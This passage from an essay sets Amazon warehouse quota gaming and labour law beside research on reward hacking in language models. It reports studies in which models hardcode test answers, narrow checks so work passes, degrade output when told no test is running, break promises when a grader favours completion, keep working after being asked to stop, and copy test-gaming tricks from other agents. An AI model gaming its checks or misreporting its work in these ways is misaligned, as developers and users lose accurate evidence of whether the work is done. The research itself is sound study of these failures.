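Training software has to estimate this slope from samples, so the result depends partly on luck. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of using the shortcut, a group of eight attempts has about a 66 percent chance (0.95 to the eighth power) of containing no shortcut, and such a group leaves the log-odds unchanged.

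Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a model must try a new behavior by chance before reinforcement learning can make it a habit. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a locked chest. In some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a player whose key has failed twice should switch tools. They controlled how often the games showed a player switching, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for winning.

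When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions in the games, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to make it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training instead cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. At about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had been too rare before.

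These habits are good because the hammer is the right tool, but the same arithmetic applies to a program with stored answers. The rule that an untried action gains nothing does not always hold. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because training on the other obstacles had strengthened a general skill of trying something else after a failure. A model rewarded for one way of fooling a test might take up another that it never used in training.

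A model also has to happen on an honest method before training can reinforce it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles, each with a visible score and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Training raised the visible score but didn't improve the hidden one. The models were competent enough to find a fairly high-scoring strategy early, and they settled into it before trying a safer one.

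A picker doesn't depend on luck in this way, because she can hear about virtual picking in the break room, work out what it would do for her rate and try it that night. She can also realize that it would get her fired and never try it. A large language model is somewhere between her and the small models in the chest game. The text it was trained on probably includes many programmers' accounts of how to fool a test, so it has a nonzero chance of trying one of these methods early in training.

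### Reward as selection

None of these calculations requires the model to know that a score exists. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner uses this point to argue that a trained model doesn't necessarily represent the reward, let alone want it. The reward is an input to the update, which strengthens whatever processes inside the model led to the rewarded behavior. Plant breeding is a better comparison than wages. A farmer who keeps seed only from the tallest wheat will get taller wheat without any plant wanting to be tall.

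In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of it. They mention a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, rather than to seek the coin or the reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this kind of selection follows an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. For any trait that shows in a model's outputs,

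change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the outputs that show the trait tend to be the ones that gain probability. The trait then spreads, whether or not it helped to earn the score.

Suppose 80 percent of programs that use the shortcut contain a comment claiming the code is fully tested, compared with 10 percent of those that don't, and the grader ignores comments. If these percentages stay the same while the shortcut grows from 5 to 50 percent of programs, the share with the comment grows from 13.5 to 45 percent. Soubki and colleagues call this kind of spread hitchhiking. If no program contained the comment, the covariance would be zero and training could not spread it.

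They tested the equation on a small model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included another person's suggested answer, which was often wrong, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training.

### When training favors a model that tracks its grader

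Turner's argument shows that we can't conclude a model wants reward just because it was trained on reward. It doesn't rule out that training could produce a model that pursues reward, and several researchers expect large-scale training to produce one. Their main reason is that figuring out what the grader checks and satisfying it works on nearly all tasks, while a trick such as storing answers works only on some.

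The update formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task in equal shares, and each has its own shortcut. Training then reinforces each shortcut on only 1 percent of the tasks, but it can reinforce a general habit of studying the grader on all of them. If both have the same advantage in score, a general habit with a starting probability of 0.05 percent gets as much reinforcement as a shortcut that starts at 5 percent, which is a hundred times more common.

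*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more careful toy model. In that model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it was very unlikely at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

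Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader wants, even where users or developers want something else. It is easy to confuse with reward hacking, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses examples to separate the two. A well-known game-playing system hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it considers hardcoding answers to the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and writes honest code instead.

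Nobody could identify that careful model from its code, because the code is just what its developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured how their behavior changed. They generated thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, describing what a grader and another authority each preferred. For example, they trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and another copy on the reverse. Neither style is better, so the difference between the copies showed whose preference the model followed. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may take such a prompt for a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

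They applied the method at four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Results changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two of these other authorities, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

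In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. The documents now described the grader as rewarding either completed tasks or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
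|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The result is hopeful in one way, because it shows that the model could keep its promise. But it did so mainly when it expected this to score well, even though in the other case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

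Other evidence suggests that some models do represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore probably played some part in earning the reward.

In o3, however, sensitivity to the grader clearly grew on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too light or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may be specific to o3's training run. The evidence so far shows that selection can produce reward-seeking, but not that it usually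 does.

Where it does, the contrast with the stower weakens. The late version of o3 acted on a belief about what would be rewarded and acted differently once that belief changed, which is much how an economist would describe a worker.

### Changing the incentive in the middle of a task

Højmark and colleagues had to train their models further to change what the models believed. In an August 2026 study of why DeepSeek v4 Pro games its tasks, other researchers changed the model's beliefs with a single message. In one task, the model had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and submit the work only if it succeeded. The instructions included a note that the automatic test of speed and appearance was temporarily off.

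In 2 of 77 attempts, the model degraded the charts to reach the target, wrote in its reasoning that no test would catch this, and submitted the work. The researchers reran one of these attempts many times from just before the decision. Telling the model that the test was back on eliminated the cheating. Telling it that the test was still off made little difference, so merely mentioning the test can't explain the result.

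The model's behavior also depended on the grader. In another task, it had to add an automatic check to a project that contained 258 errors, and then get its own work to pass the check. In 69 of 100 attempts it left errors unfixed, usually by narrowing the check to skip the faulty files. It did this less often when the instructions mentioned that a grader would inspect the check, and the drop was larger for a senior engineer than for a simple script. When the grader was a script, the model often tried to pass with a check that only looked complete.

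When one of six tests required a wrong answer, the model also hardcoded answers more often if a single failure meant a score of zero than if an honest program could earn five sixths of the points. But the amount of partial credit made no difference, which is odd for an agent weighing gains and losses.

Some of the behavior had even less to do with incentives. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to reach 150 milliseconds after being told that the dashboard work would be deleted and that nobody needed any more of it. Gemini often continued even after an explicit request to stop. Since there was nothing left to gain, this looks more like a habit left by training than a response to the situation, although a model might also have thought that the work could still be useful.

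A model's own statements about what it wants are weak evidence either way. On puzzle tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes decided to be honest, wrote "I want to pass", and then cheated. When researchers replaced such sentences with other continuations, the cheating rate fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero.

### What else a rewarded hack teaches

An update that rewards one hack can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models trainedиined to hack coding environments went on to misbehave in other settings. One explanation is that the same rewarded output fits several descriptions. A model that copies answers from a file, knowing that this is forbidden, is also breaking a rule to get a higher score. The score doesn't distinguish copying from rule-breaking, so the update may strengthen both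 tendencies.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that outside researchers had trained to hack. They measured the average shift in each model's coding style toward whatever it believed the grader preferred. The shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the training raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points. Training on particular hacks apparently strengthened a general tendency to cater to the grader.

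This explanation suggests an odd remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer includes an instruction permitting the hack in the training tasks, and leaves it out when people later use the model. The model may hack just as much during training, but because the instructions allow it, training reinforces less rule-breaking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues were among several groups to study the method. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behavior. How developers give permission also seems to matter. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite a finding by Jose and Stastny that presenting reward hacking as acceptable in documents did not prevent wider misbehavior once a model had learned to hack. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*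 proposes going further and deliberately preparing a harmless form of reward-seeking, so that flawed training strengthens it instead of something worse.

Permission would affect a warehouse worker by changing the incentive, whereas in training its purpose is to change what the model learns from the same conduct. If Amazon allowed virtual picking for a week, pickers would presumably do more of it because it would no longer put their jobs at risk. When the week ended, the risk would return and most of them would probably stop.

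### Training against a rule the model has learned

A worker can obey a quota for years and still think it wrong. Khursheed and colleagues tested how well a model keeps following its rules when a reward opposes them. They wrote a constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. Through what they call character training, they taught gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, to follow it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

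In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as math problems. They tested the models on new requests of the same kind. The ordinary model's share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 percent by then, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers nearly as often as the ordinary model.

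Even this delay doesn't seem to come from the rule against harm, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule resisted for about as long. Reminding the trained models of their constitution still left their harmful answers far above the earlier level.

The character training still affected how the models reasoned. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The ordinary model argued this way before only 34 percent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a routine optimization problem. The character-trained models had kept the habit of consulting their rules even after the reward changed what they did.

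A second experiment rewarded hacking in coding environments, and the character-trained models also learned to hack. They still hacked less than the ordinary model on short writing tasks unlike those in training, so their rule against gaming had some effect there.

People also find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them. The stower who stretches for the high shelf may tell herself that the ladder is for shorter people. But persuasion or a colleague's injury can usually change her mind, and if her target were lowered, she would have time to fetch the ladder.

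### The game of making out

So far we have treated the stower's wants as fixed, as in the multitask model. Burawoy's 1979 account of factory work gives a reason to doubt this. He and his fellow workers made a game of beating their quotas, which they called "making out". Winning meant higher pay, but as Cheon and Erickson summarize the study, Burawoy thought that neither the extra money nor pressure from management could explain how absorbed the workers became. Winning was satisfying in itself and made repetitive work easier to bear.

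If Burawoy was right, people who had taken the job for the wage came to want something that the quota had made possible, and no supervisor had to instill that desire.

An economist could reply that the workers had always wanted relief from boredom, and that the quota gave them a game that was the best relief available. One man's account of one factory can't rule this out. But both readings predict that some workers will race even when the bonus isn't worth the effort. The multitask model would not predict this if it counted only pay and fatigue.

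Amazon's system probably does less to change what workers want than Burawoy's factory did, because it offers so little for beating the expected rate. An employee who works fast only to avoid a write-up has little reason to start enjoying it. The games on Amazon's workstation screens seem designed to absorb workers in a similar way to the factory, but management chose the rules.

### How far the difference is one of degree

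Warehouses also change behavior by selection. Suppose that half the stowers in a building use a ladder to reach the high shelf and half stretch for it, and that the company dismisses the slowest tenth of the ladder users. Before any replacements arrive, the share who use the ladder falls from 50 to about 47 percent, although nobody has changed how she works. Price's equation describes this change as well as it describes a gradient update, with workers in place of outputs. Workers and models are therefore both subject to selection, and both respond to incentives, as o3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro show in the case of models.

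The two processes differ in how much of the behavior they explain and in how long the behavior lasts once the incentive is gone. Suppose the developer in the update example repairs the tests when the model takes the shortcut 95 percent of the time. The shortcut now scores 0, and honest work still averages 0.3. The first corrective push is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.014, which is less than half the push that started the habit. The model keeps taking the unrewarded shortcut while training brings the rate back down to 5 percent, which takes about 166 updates, compared with 71 for the rise to 95 percent.

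A reward-seeking model might drop the shortcut much sooner than a model acting from blind habit, as soon as it had reason to believe that the tests had changed. That would make it easier to correct, and more like a stower who hears that the quota is gone. It would also be harder to trust, because it might take up the shortcut again if it believed that nobody was checking. Burawoy's coworkers fall between the stower and the habit-driven model, since their interest in the game might have outlasted the bonus for a while.

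Workers differ in kind from models in that some of their wants come from their bodies and their lives outside work, where the quota has no direct influence on them. A stower's back hurts whatever her quota is, and discipline can't change that. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, the model's rules had no such independent source. They were stored in the same parameters that the reward changed, and training had largely eroded the rule against harm within 120 steps.

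The prediction that behavior will shift toward whatever raises the score applies to AI as well as to warehouses, because incentives and selection both cause that shift. If a prediction depends on workers resisting the quota, applying it to AI requires separate evidence that something in the model would also resist.

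## Refusing, quitting and organizing

A stower whose target leaves no time to use the ladder has options besides stretching. She can fool the system into recording work she didn't do, find another job, tell a manager that the target is unsafe, or join other workers to bargain with Amazon or press for a law. Amazon would learn nothing about the harm that the target leaves out if she fooled the system undetected. It would learn something different about that harm from each of the other responses.

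Reward hacking is the AI counterpart of fooling the system. The comparison with AI is most likely to fail for the other three responses, because they depend on a worker having a body that hurts, somewhere else to go or a right to be heard.

### What an employer learns from evasion and quitting

When a friend scans for an absent stower, a manager looking at the record has no reason to think that anyone needs more rest. The manager learns more by discovering the trick. If many workers borrowed scanners in the last hour of the shift, that would suggest people are exhausted by then, though an unsympathetic manager could read it as laziness.

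Cheon and Erickson distinguish three forms of resistance. They call two of them active and passive "consent-resistance" because they think a worker can resist a system and go along with it at the same time. For example, the stower gets her two minutes without changing the target.

The economist Albert Hirschman, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, contrasted leaving an organization with complaining to it. Departures can force a change because they harm the organization, but they reveal little about what went wrong. A stower who quits because her back hurts looks the same in the payroll data as one who quits to move to another city.

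Amazon's high turnover gives the company ambiguous information about how many workers leave because of the pace of work. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150 percent a year even before the pandemic, so the average job needed a new person about every eight months. Turnover figures generally mix people who object to the pace with people who wanted only a few months' work, found something better or lost their jobs.

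Quitting can also make a harmful target look harmless. Suppose 80 workers in a building average 300 items an hour, and another 20, who have sore backs, average 200. The building's average is 280. If the 20 leave, the average rises to 300 and reports of back pain fall, although the work is no safer. A manager who sees only those two figures may conclude that the target was reasonable.

### Complaining alone and acting together

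A worker who complains can say what the metric leaves out, which they can't do by quitting or evading it. But that worker bears the risk, while everyone in the workplace shares the benefit.

Suppose a slower pace would be worth $50 a year to each of 1,000 workers, and that complaining costs a worker $300 on average in lost shifts or the risk of dismissal. Even if her complaint were certain to succeed, she would lose $250, while the workers together would gain $50,000. If all 1,000 shared the cost, each would pay 30 cents. High turnover further weakens the incentive to complain, since someone who expects to leave in eight months would get only about $33 of the $50.

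Workers who act together share the burden, and they can also change what the employer wants to do. In the earlier example, Amazon bore 30 of an injury's total cost of 100, so spending 50 to slow down would have lost it money. A strike, a contract or a fine that added more than 20 to Amazon's share would give even a company that cared only about money a reason to slow down.

The resistance Cheon and Erickson describe is mostly individual tricks, and borrowing a scanner, which takes two people, is about as close as these tricks come to joint action. This is weak evidence that Amazon's workers don't organize. No two interviewees came from the same warehouse, so the interviews were poorly suited to finding coordination within one, and Cheon and Erickson cite other research on strikes at Amazon. Some Amazon workers have clearly acted together. In June 2015, workers at a warehouse near Poznań in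 Poland deliberately slowed down together while their German colleagues were on strike. In 2022, workers at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York City, became the first at a US Amazon warehouse to vote for a union.

A slowdown differs from metric gaming because workers deliberately make the measured output worse. Managers notice it, and the workers can say what would end it.

Bargaining has been slow. In October 2024 the Teamsters union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections and bargaining, over Amazon's refusal to recognize it. An NLRB judge heard the case in San Francisco in August 2025 and March 2026, and found that Amazon had broken the law by neither recognizing the union nor petitioning for an election. Some 20 months after the charge, the judge ordered Amazon to bargain. Dent (2026), in *Amazon ordered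 to bargain with Teamsters*, reported that the case could still set unions back. One likely reason is that the judge felt "compelled to follow the Board's guidance", and an appeal would let the board change that guidance.

Unions have meanwhile put more effort into state governments. Law360's *NYC In Spotlight Of Teamsters Latest Amazon Push* describes this shift in the Teamsters' campaign among delivery drivers and cites experts who see it as a way to make progress while the federal board is less favorable to unions. For warehouse workers, the main state-level results have been quota laws.

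### What the quota laws require

The first of the laws considered here to pass was the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021), known as AB 701. Its findings resemble the multitask model. The legislature wrote that workers who depend on these jobs often "see no alternative but to prioritize quota compliance over their own safety".

AB 701 allows quotas but limits them. It covers employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent a worker from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including the walk there and back) or complying with safety law. Employers may not discipline anyone for missing a quota that prevents any of these, or one they never disclosed.

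The stower with the ladder has a target of 250 items an hour, but she can manage only 240 if she fetches the ladder whenever she needs it. Under AB 701, her employer may not punish her for falling short if state safety law requires the ladder and the target leaves no time for it. If only a company rule requires the ladder, she doesn't have this protection. Another clause counts any action taken to comply with safety law as productive time, which should keep trips to the ladder out of her time off task but wouldn't by itself raise her count above 240.

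A worker who believes that a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety law can request 90 days of her own speed data, and the employer must supply it within 21 days. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her first request in a year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This reduces the $300 cost in the example above, though a worker still has to know about the right and trust it.

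New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act of 2022 copies much of this. *N.Y. Labor Law Section 781* also requires employers to describe any changed quota in writing within two business days and to state the quota whenever they discipline someone. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, notes that amendments weakened the act but that workers can still request aggregate speed data as well as their own. With both, a worker can tell whether she is unusually slow or the target is unusually high. The presumption in the *Unlawful retaliation* section is the same as California's. But *Section 782* bars only quotas that prevent breaks or bathroom use. It doesn't mention safety law, so it wouldn't help the stower with the ladder.

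New York's Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. According to the text published by FindLaw, employers must have a competent person write an evaluation of jobs for risks of strains and sprains, including "rapid pace", and must update it at least once a year. The evaluation must establish whether workers exposed to those risks also face discipline based on quotas, and it must use input from the people who do the job. Employers must then correct the risks or, if they show that they can't eliminate them, minimize them as far as feasible. They must consider controls that include job rotation and slower pacing, both of which Amazon's Soteria team had recommended.

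| | California, 2021 | New York, 2022 | New York, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What employers must put in writing | Each quota and the penalty for missing it | The same, plus any change and the quota behind any discipline | An evaluation of injury risks, including pace |
| What a quota may not prevent | Breaks, bathroom use, compliance with safety law | Breaks and bathroom use | No separate rule, but employers must correct the risks they find |
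| What workers can request | Their own speed data | Their own and aggregate speed data | Copies of the evaluation |

California's and New York's disclosure rules don't change the scan count, but they restrict how employers may use it. The 2024 act goes further and requires employers to look for the variable that the count omits. It sets no maximum pace, however, and much depends on whom the employer picks as the competent person. If that person's findings cause concern, a committee of workers can require a review by a certified ergonomist.

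### The fine in California

California's fine of about $5.9 million against Amazon is the best-known use of AB 701. Insurance Journal reported 59,017 violations between October 2023 and March 2024. The fine was $100 for each, less than a day's pay at the state's minimum wage. Fortune reported that complaints from workers in 2022 prompted the investigation. Some workers at one of the two warehouses were trying to unionize, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Amazon fined $5.9M over warehouse worker quotas*. This fits the idea that workers find it easier to complain as a group, although a single case can't establish it.

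Carrie Stone, who worked at the Moreno Valley warehouse, told CalMatters (2024) that she was written up for missing her rate by 1 percent on a day when she didn't know the target. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) treats Amazon's system of comparing workers with their peers as an undisclosed quota. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas to disclose.

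An employer that ranks its workers can't tell them in advance what number they must reach to avoid discipline. If the commissioner is right, discipline by ranking alone is probably unlawful in California, and not only at these two buildings. But any employer could avoid much of the law by replacing its targets with rankings if Amazon is right.

Amazon's appeal was awaiting a hearing in June 2024, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. CalMatters expected the appeals to take years, and no decision appears to have been published by December 2026.

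Even so, a disclosure law is easier to enforce than a general duty to keep workers safe. Washington State had to show that the pace at particular sites was hazardous, and its case failed. California needs to show only that a quota existed and that Amazon didn't describe it in writing. But an employer can comply fully by giving workers a written description of a dangerous quota, unless someone shows that the quota prevents breaks or compliance with safety law.

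Many employers seem to have complied. KQED reported that the commissioner's office contacted more than 1,000 employers and offered them a chance to correct their practices, but that Amazon "declined to engage", in the commissioner's words. By June 2024, officials had made nearly 100 site visits and cited four other employers since the previous fall. They estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices as a result, according to CalMatters. Complaints were fairly rare. The office received 168 in 2022, about one for every seven workplaces the law covers. This could mean that most warehouses obey the law or that most workers do not know about it.

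### The investigation at JFK8

About 6,000 people work at JFK8, and their union, the Amazon Labor Union, is now part of the Teamsters. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* credits the union with helping to pass both New York laws, but the foundation supports the union's campaign and so has a reason to overstate its role. Swirsky and Schuman (2023), in *NY Warehouse Workers Protection Act Requires Employer Disclosure on Mandated Work Speed*, cite the governor's announcement of the 2022 act, which described organized labor as a major driving force and named the Teamsters and a retail workers' union. There is therefore good evidence that unions mattered, but it is less clear how much the workers at JFK8 contributed.

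Workers there told Open Society Foundations that little had changed inside the warehouse, and that Amazon had sidestepped one law and ignored the other. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, had repeatedly hit his hand on a metal shelf while grabbing items, until one morning in 2024 he couldn't open the hand. He was out of work for nearly a year and a half, which a scan count would show only as a stop in scanning, and he lost two apartments. He returned partly because he needed the money and partly to keep campaigning.

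The Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026) announced a letter that a coalition of labor, worker advocacy and community groups sent to the state's Department of Labor on October 6, 2026. In early November the department opened an investigation into Amazon's practices at JFK8. It may find that Amazon didn't break the law. But individual workers had been getting hurt and complaining for years, and the state acted about a month after the joint letter.

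### Whether the laws reduced injuries

No published study appears to have tested whether quota laws reduce injuries. CalMatters calculated that in 2023, two years after AB 701 passed, the two fined warehouses had 6.3 and 8.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with an average of 4.8 in California warehouses. The law hadn't made those two warehouses safe, but we can't tell from these figures whether they would have been more dangerous without it.

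Under AB 701, safety officials must also alert the labor commissioner when a workplace's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average. Based on serious-injury figures alone, the Redlands warehouse would meet that threshold, at about 1.9 times the average, but the Moreno Valley warehouse would not, at 1.3 times.

A good study might compare warehouses that have just over 100 workers with those that have just under, leaving out large companies that the law covers anyway. It couldn't show much about Amazon, whose buildings are mostly far above the threshold and whose reported injury rate was falling nationally in the same years. It would also have to account for changes in reporting. Workers who feel protected from retaliation may report injuries they would once have hidden, so the recorded injury rate could rise even if the law made work safer.

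### Complaint and exit in AI training

A language model can't quit its training, and it has no recognized right to bargain over the reward. Philosophers disagree about whether it has any interests, and the harm from a flawed score usually falls on users or outsiders.

A model's closest equivalent to a worker's complaint is a report that the task is flawed. Asking for such reports sharply reduced cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments tested finished models. During training, the grader scores a report like any other attempt. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at an impossible coding task, three cheat and pass, four fail honestly, and one explains that the fourth test must be wrong. The average score is 0.375. Relative to that average, each cheating program gets +0.625, while the accurate report gets −0.375, the same as the failures, so the update makes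 reporting rarer.

This is much like punishing the worker who complains, except that nobody has to intend it. A developer can prevent it by giving full marks to accurate reports, roughly as AB 701 protects workers who complain. Somebody then has to check that the reports are accurate, because otherwise the model may learn to find fault with every difficult test.

Unlike a model, users can switch to a competitor, report bugs or ask legislators for rules. But a customer whose program fails a year later may never connect the failure with a test that the developer left out of training, whereas a stower knows that her back hurts. A law requiring developers to disclose what their graders check would therefore help a customer less than a written quota helps a stower. Some of those harmed also have no relationship with the developer to end. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't protect itself from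 OpenAI's models by canceling a subscription.

### Tricks that spread between agents

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work on a program together, with one planning, another writing code and a third reviewing it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trick for gaming the tests can pass from one agent to another.

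The researchers first trained small open models on coding tasks with weak tests, until the models regularly wrote programs that fooled the tests. They then gave fresh models some of the programs that had passed, as examples of a teammate's work. These examples came from other tasks, so the fresh models couldn't copy an answer. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

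Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5 percent of its submissions when given three examples from one of the trained models, and in 84.9 percent when given ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 69.1 and 76.5 percent. The newer Claude Opus 5 stayed between 15 and 18 percent, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent. Most of the open models also rarely copied the trick, in some cases perhaps because they didn't recognize it or couldn't carry it out. Tricks that looked like ordinary testing code generally spread further than tricks that looked out of place. Tricks also spread through shared memory and written plans, which fresh models then put into code.

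In further experiments, each agent learned from the one before it, and the original source was no longer present. On hard tasks, hacking sometimes persisted or even increased along the chain. A simplified version of the researchers' analysis shows why difficulty matters. Let x be the small share of passing programs that are hacks, k the number of examples an agent sees, θ the chance that it copies a hack when one of its examples contains one, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly. The chance of seeing a hack is about kx, so

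share of hacks at the next step ≈ x × kθ/u.

The share of hacks grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples (k) and a 10 percent chance of copying (θ), a 2 percent share falls to about 1.2 percent when agents solve 80 percent of tasks honestly (u). When they solve only 20 percent honestly, it rises to about 5 percent, because few honest programs pass and hacks make up more of what the next agent sees.

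Hu and colleagues also found that an agent assigning the work could come to favor agents that hack, even if it did not hack. A manager who gives the best shifts to the pickers with the highest recorded rates may make the same mistake.

The agents' behavior is more like pickers teaching each other virtual picking in the break room than like workers organizing. Pickers who share the trick aren't organizing, because they make no demand, and the more of them use it, the more reachable the target looks to Amazon. Workers who organize tell Amazon that the target is too high and make some sacrifice to get it lowered for everyone.

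The agents in these experiments imitated work that had passed the tests. None of the experiments required them to agree on an aim, give up reward for one another or ask anyone to repair the tests. As a trick spreads among them, a passing score gives the developer weaker evidence that a program works. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, though separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

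### When gaming is justified

The definition of gaming used here depends on what the measure's designer would credit, and a designer can refuse credit for bad reasons. Suppose a quota leaves no time to walk to the bathroom, and a stower has a friend scan for her while she goes. She is gaming the measure of her time off task. In California or New York, the law entitles her to that break and bars her employer from punishing her for missing a quota that prevents it. Many people would say she did nothing wrong, even though she deceived her employer.

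Other tricks are harder to defend. A picker who drops every long route leaves those routes to colleagues who are no better able to bear the strain. Evasion is easiest to defend when it protects the worker from a demand that nobody should make, does little harm to other people, and replaces a complaint that would have been dangerous or useless.

None of this applies to a model that stores test answers. It has no break to protect, so it lacks the stower's excuse. It is also unclear whether the model can be blamed for habits that came from updates it had no say in. When developers call such a program "gaming", they are describing a failure to do the work, and the people who wrote the tests, trained the model on them and decided to release it are mostly responsible for that failure.

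## What happens when the measure is revised

People who set a measure often revise it. A manager who sees that most workers meet a target may raise it. A developer who finds that a model stores test answers may close the loophole by hiding the tests. Either may also add something the measure left out, such as injuries or the readability of code.

Workers can see some of these revisions coming and change their behavior in advance. The classic evidence comes from an American machine shop in the 1940s.

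### The machine shop that held back

The sociologist Donald Roy worked there as a machinist for 11 months. In a 1952 article, he reported that the men restricted their output "day in and day out". Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues (2019) note in *Back to the Shop Floor* that Burawoy studied the same shop about 30 years later.

*Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (2012), a blog post with the same title as Roy's article, reprints the management writer Roger Martin's summary of Roy's figures. The shop gave each job a point value and paid a cent per point, with a minimum of 85 cents an hour. Hourly totals clustered in two ranges. Workers earned 115 to 134 points in 47 percent of hours and 35 to 54 points in 24 percent, and every other range was rare.

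The low totals came from "stinkers", jobs that earned so few points for the work required that the men gave up on beating the minimum and did just enough to avoid dismissal. The high totals came from easy jobs, which they called "gravy". If anyone turned in more than about 134 points an hour on a gravy job, the company's timing department would cut its point value, often sharply. When Roy reached 150, angry coworkers confronted him.

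The men on gravy jobs held back output because of the ratchet effect, in which good results now raise the target later. Cutting a job's points works like raising its target, since a man then has to produce more for the same pay.

Suppose a machinist could earn 150 points an hour but stops at 130. If he works at full effort for a 40-hour week, he earns an extra $8. If the department then cuts the job's value by a quarter, his best effort earns $1.125 an hour, 17.5 cents less than he made by holding back. After 46 hours at the new rate, he has lost more than the $8 he gained, and he is still working harder than when he held back.

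Roy estimated that the shop produced about half of what it could have. This figure includes the stinkers, so the ratchet effect explains only part of the loss. According to Pendleton and colleagues, Roy also saw men slow down when it would have been safe to earn more, and sometimes work fast for no economic reason.

### A target that rises with output

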